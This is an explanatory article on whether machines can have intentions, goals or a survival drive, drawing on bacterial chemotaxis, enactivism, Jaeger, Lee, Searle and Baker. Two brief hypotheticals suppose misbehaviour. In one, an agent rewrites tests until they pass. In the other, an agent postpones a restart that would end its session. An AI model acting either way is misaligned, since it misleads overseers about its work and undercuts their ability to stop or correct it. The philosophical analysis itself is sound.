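# Does machine intelligence require intentions and a drive to survive, and can machines have goals of their own?

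## The question and its terms

Philosophers of mind, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether machines can have goals of their own and whether they would need such goals to be intelligent. Before computers, the only known intelligent things were living creatures, which had needs and worked to survive. Some philosophers and biologists conclude that intelligence depends on such needs, and that a computer program has no real goals or intentions because it has no needs. Others hold that a goal that comes from a designer or from training can still be a real goal, or that a machine can be intelligent without motives of its own. Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean, and two simple cases help to separate that part from the rest.

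One case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *Escherichia coli* swims by turning thin filaments, called flagella, with small motors. When the motors run counterclockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell forward in a more or less straight line. When the motors briefly reverse, the bundle falls apart and the cell tumbles into a roughly random new direction. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) explains that the cell cannot steer but can lengthen the runs that take it towards more sugar. Receptors in the membrane control an enzyme whose signal sets off tumbles, and a rise in an attractive chemical weakens that signal. Two other enzymes slowly reset the receptors, and this lag gives the cell a short-term memory that lets it compare present and past concentrations. Because runs up the gradient last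 longer than runs down it, the cell drifts towards the sugar.

The other case is a language-model agent, a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Suppose a user writes that an invoicing program gets some totals wrong by a penny and asks the agent to fix it, without saying which files to search or which lines to change. The agent searches the files, finds a function that rounds too early and changes it. It then runs the program's tests, and when one fails, it changes a second line, runs the tests again and reports what it did.

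It is unclear what each of them wants, if anything. The bacterium may not want sugar, though that is the obvious answer. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) discuss experiments that Julius Adler published in 1969. *E. coli* was not attracted to some chemicals that it digests thoroughly, but was attracted to some that it cannot digest. Certain mutants could still digest a chemical that no longer attracted them. This evidence suggests that the cell pursues whatever excites its receptors, whether or not that feeds it. But other researchers later saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, a food that had not attracted it in Adler's experiments. And in another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the digestion of an attractive chemical ends the attraction to that chemical only. Candidates for what the bacterium wants therefore include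 sugar, a receptor signal, nourishment and continued life. The word "want" may also imply too much, since responding to a stimulus is not the same as feeling anything, as Thompson (2025) points out in *Could All Life Be Sentient*.

It is also unclear what goal the agent has, if any. It may be trying to produce a correct program, pass the tests, win the user's approval, or achieve whatever its training rewarded. An agent that rewrote the tests until they passed would resemble a cell swimming towards a sugar it cannot digest.

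### Intentionality and intention

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief that it will rain is about rain. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the image behind it is of the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, fears and memories all have intentionality, and in a sense sentences and pictures do too. Philosophers therefore distinguish original intentionality, which a system has by itself, from derived intentionality, which words on a page get from the people who use them.

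An intention is narrower, a commitment to a course of action that guides later planning and conduct. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which a person fills in as the time for action approaches. On this account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), even a person's strongest desire can fail to be an intention, because desire need not involve a commitment to act. Someone who intends to fly to Lisbon on Friday has stopped weighing whether to go, looks for a way to the airport, and turns down a dinner on Friday night, while someone who only longs to go may do none of this.

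Aboutness can therefore occur without intentions. A person's belief that it rained yesterday is about the rain but does not commit the believer to doing anything. The bacterium is a more doubtful example. The state of its receptors varies with the sugar outside, so one might say that they carry information about sugar in the way that smoke means fire. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, notes that theories which build the aboutness of thought on such regularities have had great difficulty explaining misrepresentation. Smoke without fire is not an error in the way a false belief is. A receptor that responds to an indigestible sugar may be in error, but only if its job is to detect food, which is already a claim about purposes. Either way, the cell has no intentions in Bratman's sense, because it does not settle on plans that constrain its later choices.

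The agent presents almost the opposite difficulty. Near the start of its work, it may write that it will reproduce the error, correct the rounding, and then run the tests. Its later steps may follow that text and return to it after a setback. From the outside, this looks like an intention. It remains an open question whether the text is about the invoicing program for the agent itself, or only for the people who read it.

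### Goals and self-preservation

A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. Producing an outcome regularly is plainly not enough to have it as a goal, since fire regularly turns wood to ash, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, ants building a nest act in a sense in which fire does not. The system may also need to represent the outcome mentally, but this is disputed. The encyclopedia's *Agency* entry describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that bacteria are "minimal agents", which regulate their interactions with their surroundings in accord with a goal, their own continued existence, without representing that goal.

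An intrinsic goal arises from the system's own organisation and matters to the system itself, while an assigned goal comes from a designer, a training process or a user's instruction. The repair of the invoicing program looks like an assigned goal, and a thermostat's target temperature is one. Cummins (2020), in *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account*, observes that the sugar-seeking cell of the philosophical literature is formally much the same kind of device as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, since it corrects itself by feedback until it settles on a set point. They differ in where the set point comes from. A user chooses the temperature and a programmer chooses the missile's target, while the cell's purpose, on the account Cummins examines, originates with the cell. In support of this view, the biologist Francisco Varela (1997) argued in *Patterns of Life*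 that sugar has significance as food only for a cell whose metabolism uses it to keep itself going, and that without the cell there is only chemistry. Thompson (2011) adds that more sugar is better than less for the bacterium. It is much less clear that correct totals make anything better or worse for the agent.

Goals can also be final or instrumental. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Searching the files is instrumental to repairing the program. The repair may be the agent's final goal or a means to the user's approval. For the bacterium, if it has goals at all, reaching the sugar would be instrumental and staying alive would be final, though the cell does not reason from one to the other.

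Self-preservation is any behaviour, whatever its cause, that prevents, delays or reverses a system's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The counterpart in organisms is avoiding death, as *E. coli* does when it swims away from toxic ions and extreme acidity. A survival motive is a final goal of continuing to exist, and it is only one possible cause of self-preservation. Suppose the agent's computer is due to restart in ten minutes, which would end its session, and the agent postpones the restart. It may have a survival motive. It may also have postponed the restart only because its tests take twelve minutes, in which case it would have allowed the restart once they finished. Training may have rewarded completed runs and so strengthened a habit of removing interruptions. Or the model may be reproducing the behaviour of machines in stories that resist being switched off. An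 observer can't distinguish these causes from a single occasion, but could change the conditions, for example by letting the tests finish first and seeing whether the agent still interferes.

### How a language-model agent is made

Developers start with a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a very large body of text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The penalty is near zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. The software adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and over trillions of tokens this produces a model that continues text well. Training might give the model goals in two ways. First,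 the procedure optimises accurate prediction, so the model might come to pursue accurate prediction, although a trained system does not necessarily pursue what its training optimised. Second, the text is full of people who want things, make plans and fear death. A model that can continue such text has learned the pattern of having goals well enough to produce it, which may or may not amount to having them.

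A model trained only to predict text may answer a request with more requests of the same kind, because lists of requests also occur in text. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reward. In reward training, the model attempts a task, and a person, another model or an automatic check such as a set of software tests gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the network to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A goal might enter here as a lasting disposition towards whatever was rewarded, which could be what the developers intended or something that merely tended to accompany it. Instructions come next, and they normally leave the network's numbers unchanged. A developer's standing text describes how the model should behave, and the user's request then places a goal in the model's input for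 the length of the session. Finally, the model may use tools through a surrounding program, which runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to its input and calls it again until the work is done or a limit stops it. A goal might enter here too, since the model can write intermediate aims that no person gave it and work from them in later steps.

### The argument

The case against machine intelligence that draws on all these terms has four steps.

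1. Intelligence requires goals of one's own.
2. Such goals arise only in a system with something at stake in its own continuation.
3. Machines have nothing at stake.
4. So machines are not truly intelligent.

The conclusion follows only if "goals of one's own" keeps the same meaning throughout, and the phrase has at least two meanings. In *Philosophy of AI*, Müller treats it as an open question whether a nonliving system can have "real goals", by which he means goals that have subjective value to the system and that it recognises as important after reflection. Bacteria do not reflect, so the bacterium has no goals of its own in this sense, and step 2 needs other support. If the phrase means only the unreflective goal of continuing to exist, the bacterium may well qualify, but then step 1 needs an explanation of why repairing a program or proving a theorem should depend on such a goal. Step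 3 is also ambiguous, because it could describe existing machines or every machine that anyone could build.

The main positions in the debate differ over which of these steps they accept. Those who think intelligence requires no motives of its own reject step 1. They can cite a definition that Müller calls classical, on which intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", whoever set the goals. Those who think having goals depends on how a system is organised and behaves reject step 2, since the right kind of system would have goals whether or not its own continuation was at stake. Those who think almost any goal gives a reason for self-preservation challenge step 3, because a machine with an unfinished task has an instrumental stake in staying switched on. Researchers who hope to build needs into machines can accept steps 1 and 2 but deny that step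 3 holds for all possible machines. Those who think a machine's intentions belong to its makers and users mostly accept the conclusion, but they don't need step 2. For example, John Searle, whose argument Müller reconstructs, held that a computer manipulates symbols by their form alone and that this never gives them meaning. Those who think only living things have goals of their own accept steps 2 and 3, and those who hold the strongest form of this view accept the whole argument.

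## The view that only living things have goals of their own

Step 2 of the argument holds that goals of one's own arise only in a system with something at stake in its own continuation. This idea owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who published *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. Jonas began with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the matter it has, an organism lasts by replacing its matter. It takes in food, builds some of it into its body and gets rid of what it has broken down. Its form persists while the particles that compose it change. Di Paolo explains in a review of the book that this frees the organism from depending on the particular particles it has today, but leaves it in need of fresh ones. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom".

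He thought machines are not in this condition. A thermostat is still a thermostat when it is switched off, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps working to exist. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, quote his conclusion that the organism, "threatened with extinction", is "concerned in existing". This concern is no more than an interest in continuing to exist.

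Jonas argued that we have reason to think a bacterium is concerned about something, even if chemistry can describe everything it does, because human beings are organisms too and know need from the inside. An intellect without a body might look at metabolism and see only a chemical pattern that is convenient to treat as one thing. A person who has been hungry knows of at least one case where metabolism involves more than that, and evolution connects that case to the rest of life. The argument is weaker for organisms that are less like us. It gives a good reason to think that a hungry dog has something at stake, but a bacterium is like us mostly in its chemistry, and the question was whether there is more to it than chemistry.

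### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same condition without mentioning concern. In the early 1970s they introduced the term autopoiesis for the way a system such as a living cell continuously makes the parts and processes that compose it. In the 1990s, Varela defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components that regenerate the network and set the system apart from its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic, because cars do not rebuild the factory. In a cell, the chemical network builds a membrane that keeps the network from dispersing into the water outside.

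The biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr published a fuller account in 2021, which Jaeger (2023) uses as the standard case in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Hofmeyr's account has three parts: enzymes, the fluid inside the cell (the milieu) and the membrane. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, and together they make the cell's materials, including new proteins and the fats of the membrane. A new protein is a chain that must fold into the right shape to work, and it folds correctly only if the milieu has the right composition. Proteins in the membrane maintain that composition by letting in nutrients and salts and removing waste. These transport proteins and the membrane's fats also come from the enzymes, and they assemble properly only in a suitable milieu. If the membrane leaked badly, the milieu would change, new enzymes would misfold, and the cell would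 be unable to repair the leak.

A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does not make its own wick. Jaeger distinguishes organisms from flames and hurricanes by how they use energy. An organism uses it to build structures that channel the flow of energy and matter, and those structures help to build one another.

All these parts wear out, so the cell is precarious, meaning that it breaks down unless its own activity keeps renewing it. On this view, goals arise from this need for renewal. Sugar helps the renewal continue, and a poison that damages the membrane interferes with it. Nobody had to decide that sugar is good for the cell and the poison bad, because the difference follows from how the cell stays in existence. The cell therefore seems to have its own standard of success, unlike a thermostat.

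Maturana and Varela did not at first draw this conclusion. *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, which set out their theory, rejects characterising living things by function or purpose, and its chapter *Dispensability of Teleonomy* argues that such notions are unnecessary for understanding how living things are organised. In *Living Systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) use this earlier position to argue against the later one, which Varela himself came to hold. No one thinks that a candle flame consumes wax in order to go on existing, or that it values oxygen, and they argue that the circular organisation of a cell does not justify such language either. They find two senses of "autonomy" in Evan Thompson's work. A system may be autonomous because it governs itself and takes no outside commands, or because its processes form a closed circle in which each depends on the others. The second sense describes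 dynamics and includes no norms, so a theorist has to add something to get from it to self-government. Villalobos and Ward trace that addition to Jonas's appeal to inner experience.

The criticism seems right but incomplete. Salt spray is bad for a steel bridge in the sense that it shortens the bridge's existence, but nobody concludes that the bridge has goals. A cell is different because it is both the thing at risk of decay and the thing that acts against it. That may be a good reason to describe the cell as having goals, but it is not a conclusive one. Froese and Ziemke similarly concede that precarious metabolism does not logically entail a meaningful point of view, and they ask readers to judge the proposed link by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

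### Why sensing and acting are not enough

Froese and Ziemke belong to the enactive school, which holds that thinking grows out of a living thing's efforts to keep itself going. They were writing for roboticists, many of whom had been giving machines bodies, sensors and motors since the late 1980s, partly in the hope that a machine that dealt with the world directly would find things in it meaningful. Such a robot works in a closed loop: its movements change what its sensors pick up, and this changes its next movements. Froese and Ziemke accept that purposeful behaviour requires such a loop but deny that the loop is enough, as Jonas had when he criticised cybernetics, the early science of feedback. A thermostat also works in a closed loop, but its goal is still its designer's.

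Froese and Ziemke do not think a designer can solve the problem by adding motives as an extra component. One of their examples is a robot with two additional inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer reads them as hunger and thirst. Another example is a hypothetical robot that must keep moving about on a table without falling off. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who proposed it, were willing to call it cognitive as long as it satisfied these constraints. Froese and Ziemke reply by adding an arbitrary constraint, that the robot must stay on one side of the table. A robot that wanders across the middle now counts as failing, but this matters only to the experimenter and makes no difference to the robot.

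The example is most convincing if the new rule exists only in the experimenter's notebook. If the designer instead builds the rule into the controller, so that the robot turns back whenever it nears the middle, then the robot itself is different, and an observer who knew nothing about the designer could discover the difference. Froese and Ziemke would still say that the goal is not the robot's own, because crossing the line does not threaten its existence. But that reason assumes the claim they set out to support, so this version of the example can't be evidence for it.

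Froese and Ziemke propose two requirements. The first is constitutive autonomy, which a system has if its processes depend on one another and together keep producing the system under conditions that would otherwise break it up. This is autopoiesis without the restriction to molecular systems, and Froese and Ziemke hold that no system has purposes of its own without it. By itself, though, it gives only a very crude standard of what is good for the system, because the system either continues or ceases, and all events that don't destroy it count as equally good.

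Froese and Ziemke's other requirement is adaptivity, which they take from Di Paolo. It explains how circumstances can be promising or threatening, to different degrees, for a system that is still alive. The states in which a cell could survive can be pictured as a region with a boundary. A merely robust cell drifts about inside the region and dies if it crosses the boundary. An adaptive cell detects when it is heading towards the boundary and acts to slow or reverse that course before it gets there. For example, a cell that is slowly losing water might begin to take in more while the loss is still harmless. Froese and Ziemke call this activity sense-making and argue that it requires both adaptivity and constitutive autonomy. They do not claim that these two requirements are enough for intentional agency, and they expect others to follow.

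These requirements cast some doubt on the usual example, the swimming of *E. coli*. Adler's experiments suggested that the bacterium swims toward chemicals its receptors detect, whether or not it can feed on them. If so, its swimming resembles a thermostat's feedback loop, except that it was shaped by evolution rather than a designer. The cell as a whole makes itself, but this behaviour may not be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. *Azospirillum* is a better example because it loses its attraction to a chemical when it can no longer digest it.

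### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Jaeger, who works on biology and philosophy at the University of Vienna, extends this reasoning to every algorithm, meaning any precisely defined procedure that a computer can carry out automatically. He thinks there is almost no chance that a language model will ever have natural agency. Because he considers setting one's own goals a mark of general intelligence, he concludes that language models will not have general intelligence either. He bases his argument on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

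One difference is self-manufacture. An organism's primary goal is to keep making itself, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm's goal always comes from outside, even if it is as broad as completing phrases in some language. A program does no work to stay in existence. Its owners can store it, erase it and load it again years later, and it will perform exactly as before. In Jaeger's words, "an algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

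Another difference is that engineers separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can, so that one machine can run many programs, while cells have no such separation. A gene specifies the sequence of a protein, but the protein works only after it has folded, and folding is a physical process that depends on the state of the whole cell and that no gene spells out. Some of the resulting proteins form the machinery that reads the genes, as if a program built the computer that ran it. In a robot, people supply the sensors and motors, along with the rules that connect them to the software. This difference seems to support the point about self-manufacture more than it adds to it. It explains why software has nothing at stake: the program does not make or maintain what it depends on.

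The last difference is that organisms live in a large world and algorithms in a small one, terms Jaeger takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every possible problem is well defined. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger argues that no procedure can do this in general, because searching for a solution requires first deciding what is relevant, which is itself a search that needs limits, and so on in an endless regress. Organisms avoid the regress because they have needs, which make whatever bears on their survival relevant to them. Even bacteria have evolved to tell nutrients from toxins. An algorithm has no needs, so nothing is relevant to it, and it works only on problems that someone has already put into a definite form.

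The argument from relevance is the part of this case that has aged worst. The agent in the invoicing example had to work out for itself which files mattered, and it did. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a paper written to revise the enactive view from within, grants that language models have in practice overcome the problem of commonsense knowledge, which earlier AI had failed to solve for decades. Jaeger could answer that a model's world, however vast, is still "small" because it consists entirely of formatted data. That may be so, but "small world" then describes only how the system is built. It no longer predicts what the system will be unable to do, as the argument from relevance was supposed to.

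One objection to the point about self-manufacture is that a computer can simulate it. John von Neumann's work on cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change by simple rules, showed that patterns in a program can reproduce themselves. Other researchers have written programs whose operations rewrite the program's own rules. Jaeger accepts all this but replies that present AI systems do not work this way. That is true, but it tells us little about later systems. He also cites mathematical arguments, from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others, that no algorithm can capture a living cell completely. Even if these arguments are correct, someone would still need to show that goals depend on what a simulation leaves out.

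His better reply concerns the hardware. A simulated cell repairs a simulated membrane, while engineers and a power company keep the actual computer running. Someone could stop the program halfway through and resume it next year, and the simulated cell would be unharmed. But a simulated cell that fails to repair itself may well fall apart within the simulation, so at that level it seems precarious. Defenders of the view disagree about whether that counts. Froese and Ziemke require only that a system generate its own identity "at some level of description", which leaves room for simulated cells. Jaeger requires self-production in physical matter. Even he does not exclude every artificial system, since he expects that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

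### What language models lack

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same ideas to language models in more detail. They use three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. The system must make or at least sustain itself as an individual, its norms must come from what it needs to continue existing, and it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They think a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient meets all three.

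They argue that a language model is not an individual, because its existence depends on people and equipment. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which is unaffected by what it processes or whether it processes anything. The model also has no norms of its own. Developers choose the penalty that training reduces, and a model that does badly is in no danger of falling apart. Their verdict on the remaining condition is mixed. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and when developers add memory, planning and tools, the model initiates more of what happens. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such agents are partly more than reactive, but deny that they are genuine agents.

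As evidence that models lack norms, they observe that a model can often identify its own errors when asked but does not notice them unprompted. This fits present agents less well, since the invoicing agent reacted to a failed test without being asked. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version of the objection that allows for this. It argues that language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without outside signals, and that people fix the criteria of success in advance. But human programmers also rely on tests, and their employers often fix the criteria. If there is a difference, it must be that failure matters to the programmer and not to the model. The objection then depends on precariousness again, and the observation about unnoticed errors adds little to it.

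Barandiaran and Almendros describe a language model as an automaton, a "library-that-talks". Its behaviour has the structure of purposeful behaviour because it learned from texts that purposeful people wrote. They are more cautious than Jaeger about the future, and say that some form of digital agency may yet be discovered, which would depend on how its processes were organised.

### Reproduction, and acting against survival

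The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee makes an evolutionary version of the argument in the book *Birth of Intelligence*. According to The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), Lee defines intelligence as the ability of living things to solve complex problems in many environments in order to replicate themselves. By this definition, bacteria and trees have some intelligence, but present AI has none because it solves problems people chose. Lee compares brains to representatives that act for a client. Genes cannot react to events within a lifetime, so they in effect delegate to brains that can learn, and evolution removes brains that too often work against the genes. AI acts for humans in the same way, and Lee expects this to continue as long as computers do not physically reproduce themselves.

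Lee differs from Jonas and Jaeger in taking the copying of genes, rather than the continued existence of the individual organism, to be what is at stake. A mule, which is almost always sterile, maintains itself as well as a horse does, so Jonas would say that it has as much at stake. On Lee's view, the mule's abilities presumably count as intelligence only because of what they did for its ancestors. Lee also says explicitly that a computer's materials are not what prevents it from being intelligent. He makes goals part of the definition of intelligence, whereas Jaeger first argues that organisms have goals and then that general intelligence requires them.

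The comparison with representatives also creates a difficulty for Lee. If brains work for genes, they are in something like the position he assigns to AI. Yet people have goals of their own, and these can conflict with the interests of their genes, as the review notes in discussing addiction and suicide. So a thing shaped to serve something else can end up with its own goals. Lee may have other reasons to deny that AI has done so, but the fact that it was made to serve isn't enough.

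Organisms that act against their own survival are a problem for Jaeger too, since he says that the primary goal of any organism is to stay alive. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, the idea that an organism can spread its genes by helping relatives that carry copies of them. He treats human suicide as a peculiar exception that takes considerable effort because it has to overcome an innate instinct. Inclusive fitness explains well why bees that die this way evolved. But Jaeger is in effect borrowing Lee's standard for cases that do not fit his own, because the sting benefits the colony and the genes, while step 2 was about the system's stake in its own continuation.

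A better defence would distinguish between having something at stake and aiming to protect it. A hunger striker's body is at risk, but her aim is political, and she may be willing to die for it. On this reading, a system must be precarious to have goals at all, but its other goals need not serve survival. Barandiaran and Almendros hold a similar view, arguing that a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through action and has norms beyond biological ones. For example, a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because of who she takes herself to be. Di Paolo raises the underlying question of whether values that life has introduced can outgrow the value of life itself, and finds that Jonas did not answer it. The weaker claim fits the cases of bees and hunger strikers well, but it is harder to support, because its defenders must explain why a system has to be at risk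 in order to have aims unrelated to that risk.

### From bacteria to thought

The argument so far does not show that a bacterium thinks. Jaeger says that natural agency requires neither cognition nor intention, so the cell's goals are far simpler than a plan to fly to Lisbon on Friday. Jonas tried to connect such simple goals to human ones through a series of transitions. An animal that moves has to cross a gap between itself and its food, and since this takes time, it must keep wanting what it does not yet have. Jonas places desire and fear in that interval. Sight then lets animals perceive whole objects at a distance, and human beings learn to picture absent things and finally themselves, including the fact that they will die. Di Paolo finds the argument firm for metabolism but only intuitively plausible for the transition to animal life.

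Froese and Ziemke adapt five steps from Thompson that begin by equating life with constitutive autonomy plus adaptivity and end by equating sense-making with cognition. Cognition can be defined that way, but then a bacterium has cognition by definition, and the steps give no reason to think that proving a theorem is a more elaborate form of what the bacterium does.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, so computers are unlikely to be conscious however capable they become. This view, called biological naturalism, is easy to confuse with Jaeger's. But someone could accept it and reject Jaeger's, because it leaves open whether a machine could be intelligent or pursue goals without being conscious.

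### Whether life is necessary

Even if every precarious, adaptive system that makes itself has goals of its own, other systems might have them too. Froese and Ziemke do argue that only such systems have goals of their own, but largely by elimination. They argue that a loop of sensing and acting is not enough, that adding a component labelled "motivation" is not enough, and that living things have something more. To complete the argument, they would have to rule out the other things that might be added to a loop, such as memory, a model of the world, long-term plans, or the ability to revise a goal in the light of other goals.

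The school's own concepts also make life seem less essential than its slogans imply. Varela introduced organisational closure in the late 1970s because he wanted a notion of autonomy that did not require a self-producing molecular system, and he and later writers have applied it to nervous systems, immune systems and even societies. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) separates strong autopoietic enactivism, which ties autonomy to metabolism, from "soft" accounts that allow artificial forms of self-maintenance. The network of habits in Barandiaran and Almendros also suggests that life may not be essential. If habits that sustain themselves can give a person norms, then whether a machine can have goals of its own depends on whether anything in it sustains itself in a comparable way, and not simply on whether it is alive. A defender of the strong view can reply that human habits exist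 only in living bodies and may get their importance from them, which is possible but so far only an assertion.

Language models make the choice more pressing. Enactive theorists long held that a system without a living point of view could not use language competently. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that, now that such systems do, either they make sense of things without being alive or competent language use does not require sense-making. The paper takes the first option and accepts language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. Jaeger would presumably take the second and call their competence mimicry. He could then still claim that only living things have goals of their own, but he would have to explain why intelligence should depend on such goals when so much of what they were supposed to make possible can apparently occur without them.

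## The view that a machine's intentions belong to its makers and users

Jaeger calls the competence of language models mimicry because they are not alive. An older argument leads to much the same conclusion without reference to life. According to this argument, a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it, so anything that looks like the machine's own intention is one of theirs.

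The argument relies on the philosopher John Haugeland's distinction between original and derived intentionality. Derived intentionality always comes from something that already has intentionality, as Haugeland explains to Costas Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). Most philosophers had assumed that only minds have original intentionality, and Haugeland named the distinction so that people could ask whether this is true.

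Daniel Dennett illustrates the distinction with an encyclopedia in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), though he ultimately rejects the usual way of drawing it. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for readers. If someone loads its text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user may feel that somebody is there, but the computer seems to be as much a tool as the printed encyclopedia was.

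Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes a counterpart for action, in which a machine's agency would derive from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. People who hold this view can accept that machines do a lot of work unsupervised. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. The invoicing agent would be such a tool. When it writes that it will correct the rounding, only the user intends the correction, much as a letter can convey its writer's intention without having one itself.

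### The Chinese room

John Searle gave the best-known argument for this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader can tell that he didn't. Schank's programs could draw similar conclusions from stored information about restaurants, and some researchers said that the programs literally understood the stories.

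Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which shapes to send out in response to the shapes that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the papers he sends back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. The argument can be stated in five steps.

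1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person could follow any such rules for Chinese and still understand no Chinese.
3. So following such rules is not enough for understanding.
4. All that a program contributes to a computer is that the computer follows such rules.
5. So no computer understands anything merely because of the program it runs.

Searle also concludes that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is solely in the minds of the people who program and use them. This goes further than step 5, because even if a program is not enough for meaning, something else about a computer might supply it, such as the computer's connections to the world or the history that shaped it. Much of the later debate is about whether either of these could.

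Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, and he allows that an artificial one might think if it had the same causal powers. He leaves open whether Martians with a different chemistry could have intentionality, and compares this to asking whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. Unlike Jaeger, he does not require a thinking thing to make itself or have anything at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he is arguing against functionalism, the theory that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles.

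According to what Searle calls the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders might say that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. But Searle points out that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thinks the only reason to say the Chinese subsystem understands is that it gives the right answers, but the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

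Haugeland considers the original example irrelevant because the man is doing the processor's job, and nobody had suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. The memorised version avoids this objection but assumes that a man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. Yet a computer can emulate an older machine that opens files the computer's own software cannot. The man's failure to understand Chinese is therefore weak evidence that the system he is running doesn't understand it, though it doesn't follow that the system understands anything.

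The example is also hard to picture accurately. A language model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers performs very roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation a second, a person would need more than six thousand years to produce one word. We may not learn much about a process of that size from our intuitions about a man sorting papers, though Searle could reply that speed makes no difference in principle.

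The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle notes that this concedes part of his case, because it adds causal relations with the world to the handling of symbols. He argues that the addition achieves nothing. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot or intend to move its arm. Searle is again looking for understanding in the man when the claim was about the robot. But he shows that plugging in a camera isn't obviously enough to make a symbol mean "hamburger", so anyone who offers the robot reply needs to say what sort of connection would be enough.

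Searle argues from a lack of meaning to a lack of intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in the other direction, that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Someone who accepted both arguments would need a separate reason to deny either that models have meaning or that they have intentions, since otherwise each denial would rest on the other.

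### Baker on the first person

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker gave a separate reason to deny machines intentions in *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981). As Berkich presents her argument, a thing can act only if it can form intentions, and it can form intentions only if it has an irreducible first-person perspective. Machines lack this perspective, so they cannot act. Berkich adds that, since her title is about what computers *can't* do, Baker needs the stronger claim that machines necessarily lack this perspective.

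Baker took her account of intention from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". No name or description can replace the word "I" in this thought. Oedipus, for example, can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he himself is the killer. Baker argued that a computer has only the information it gets by applying rules to its input, and that no amount of third-person information compels a shift to the first person. She concluded that computers cannot lie, make promises or try to avoid mistakes, because these all involve intentions.

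A present-day agent could be in something like Oedipus's position. Suppose a user asks it to find which process is slowing down a server, and the answer is process 4112, which is the agent itself. It could read everything the server has recorded about process 4112 and still not pause its own work. Baker is right that such a description isn't enough for a thought about oneself, but it isn't enough for Oedipus either, and people somehow get from such descriptions to thoughts about themselves. The agent can look up its own process number and then behave differently. It may still lack self-consciousness, so the dispute is about whether intending requires it.

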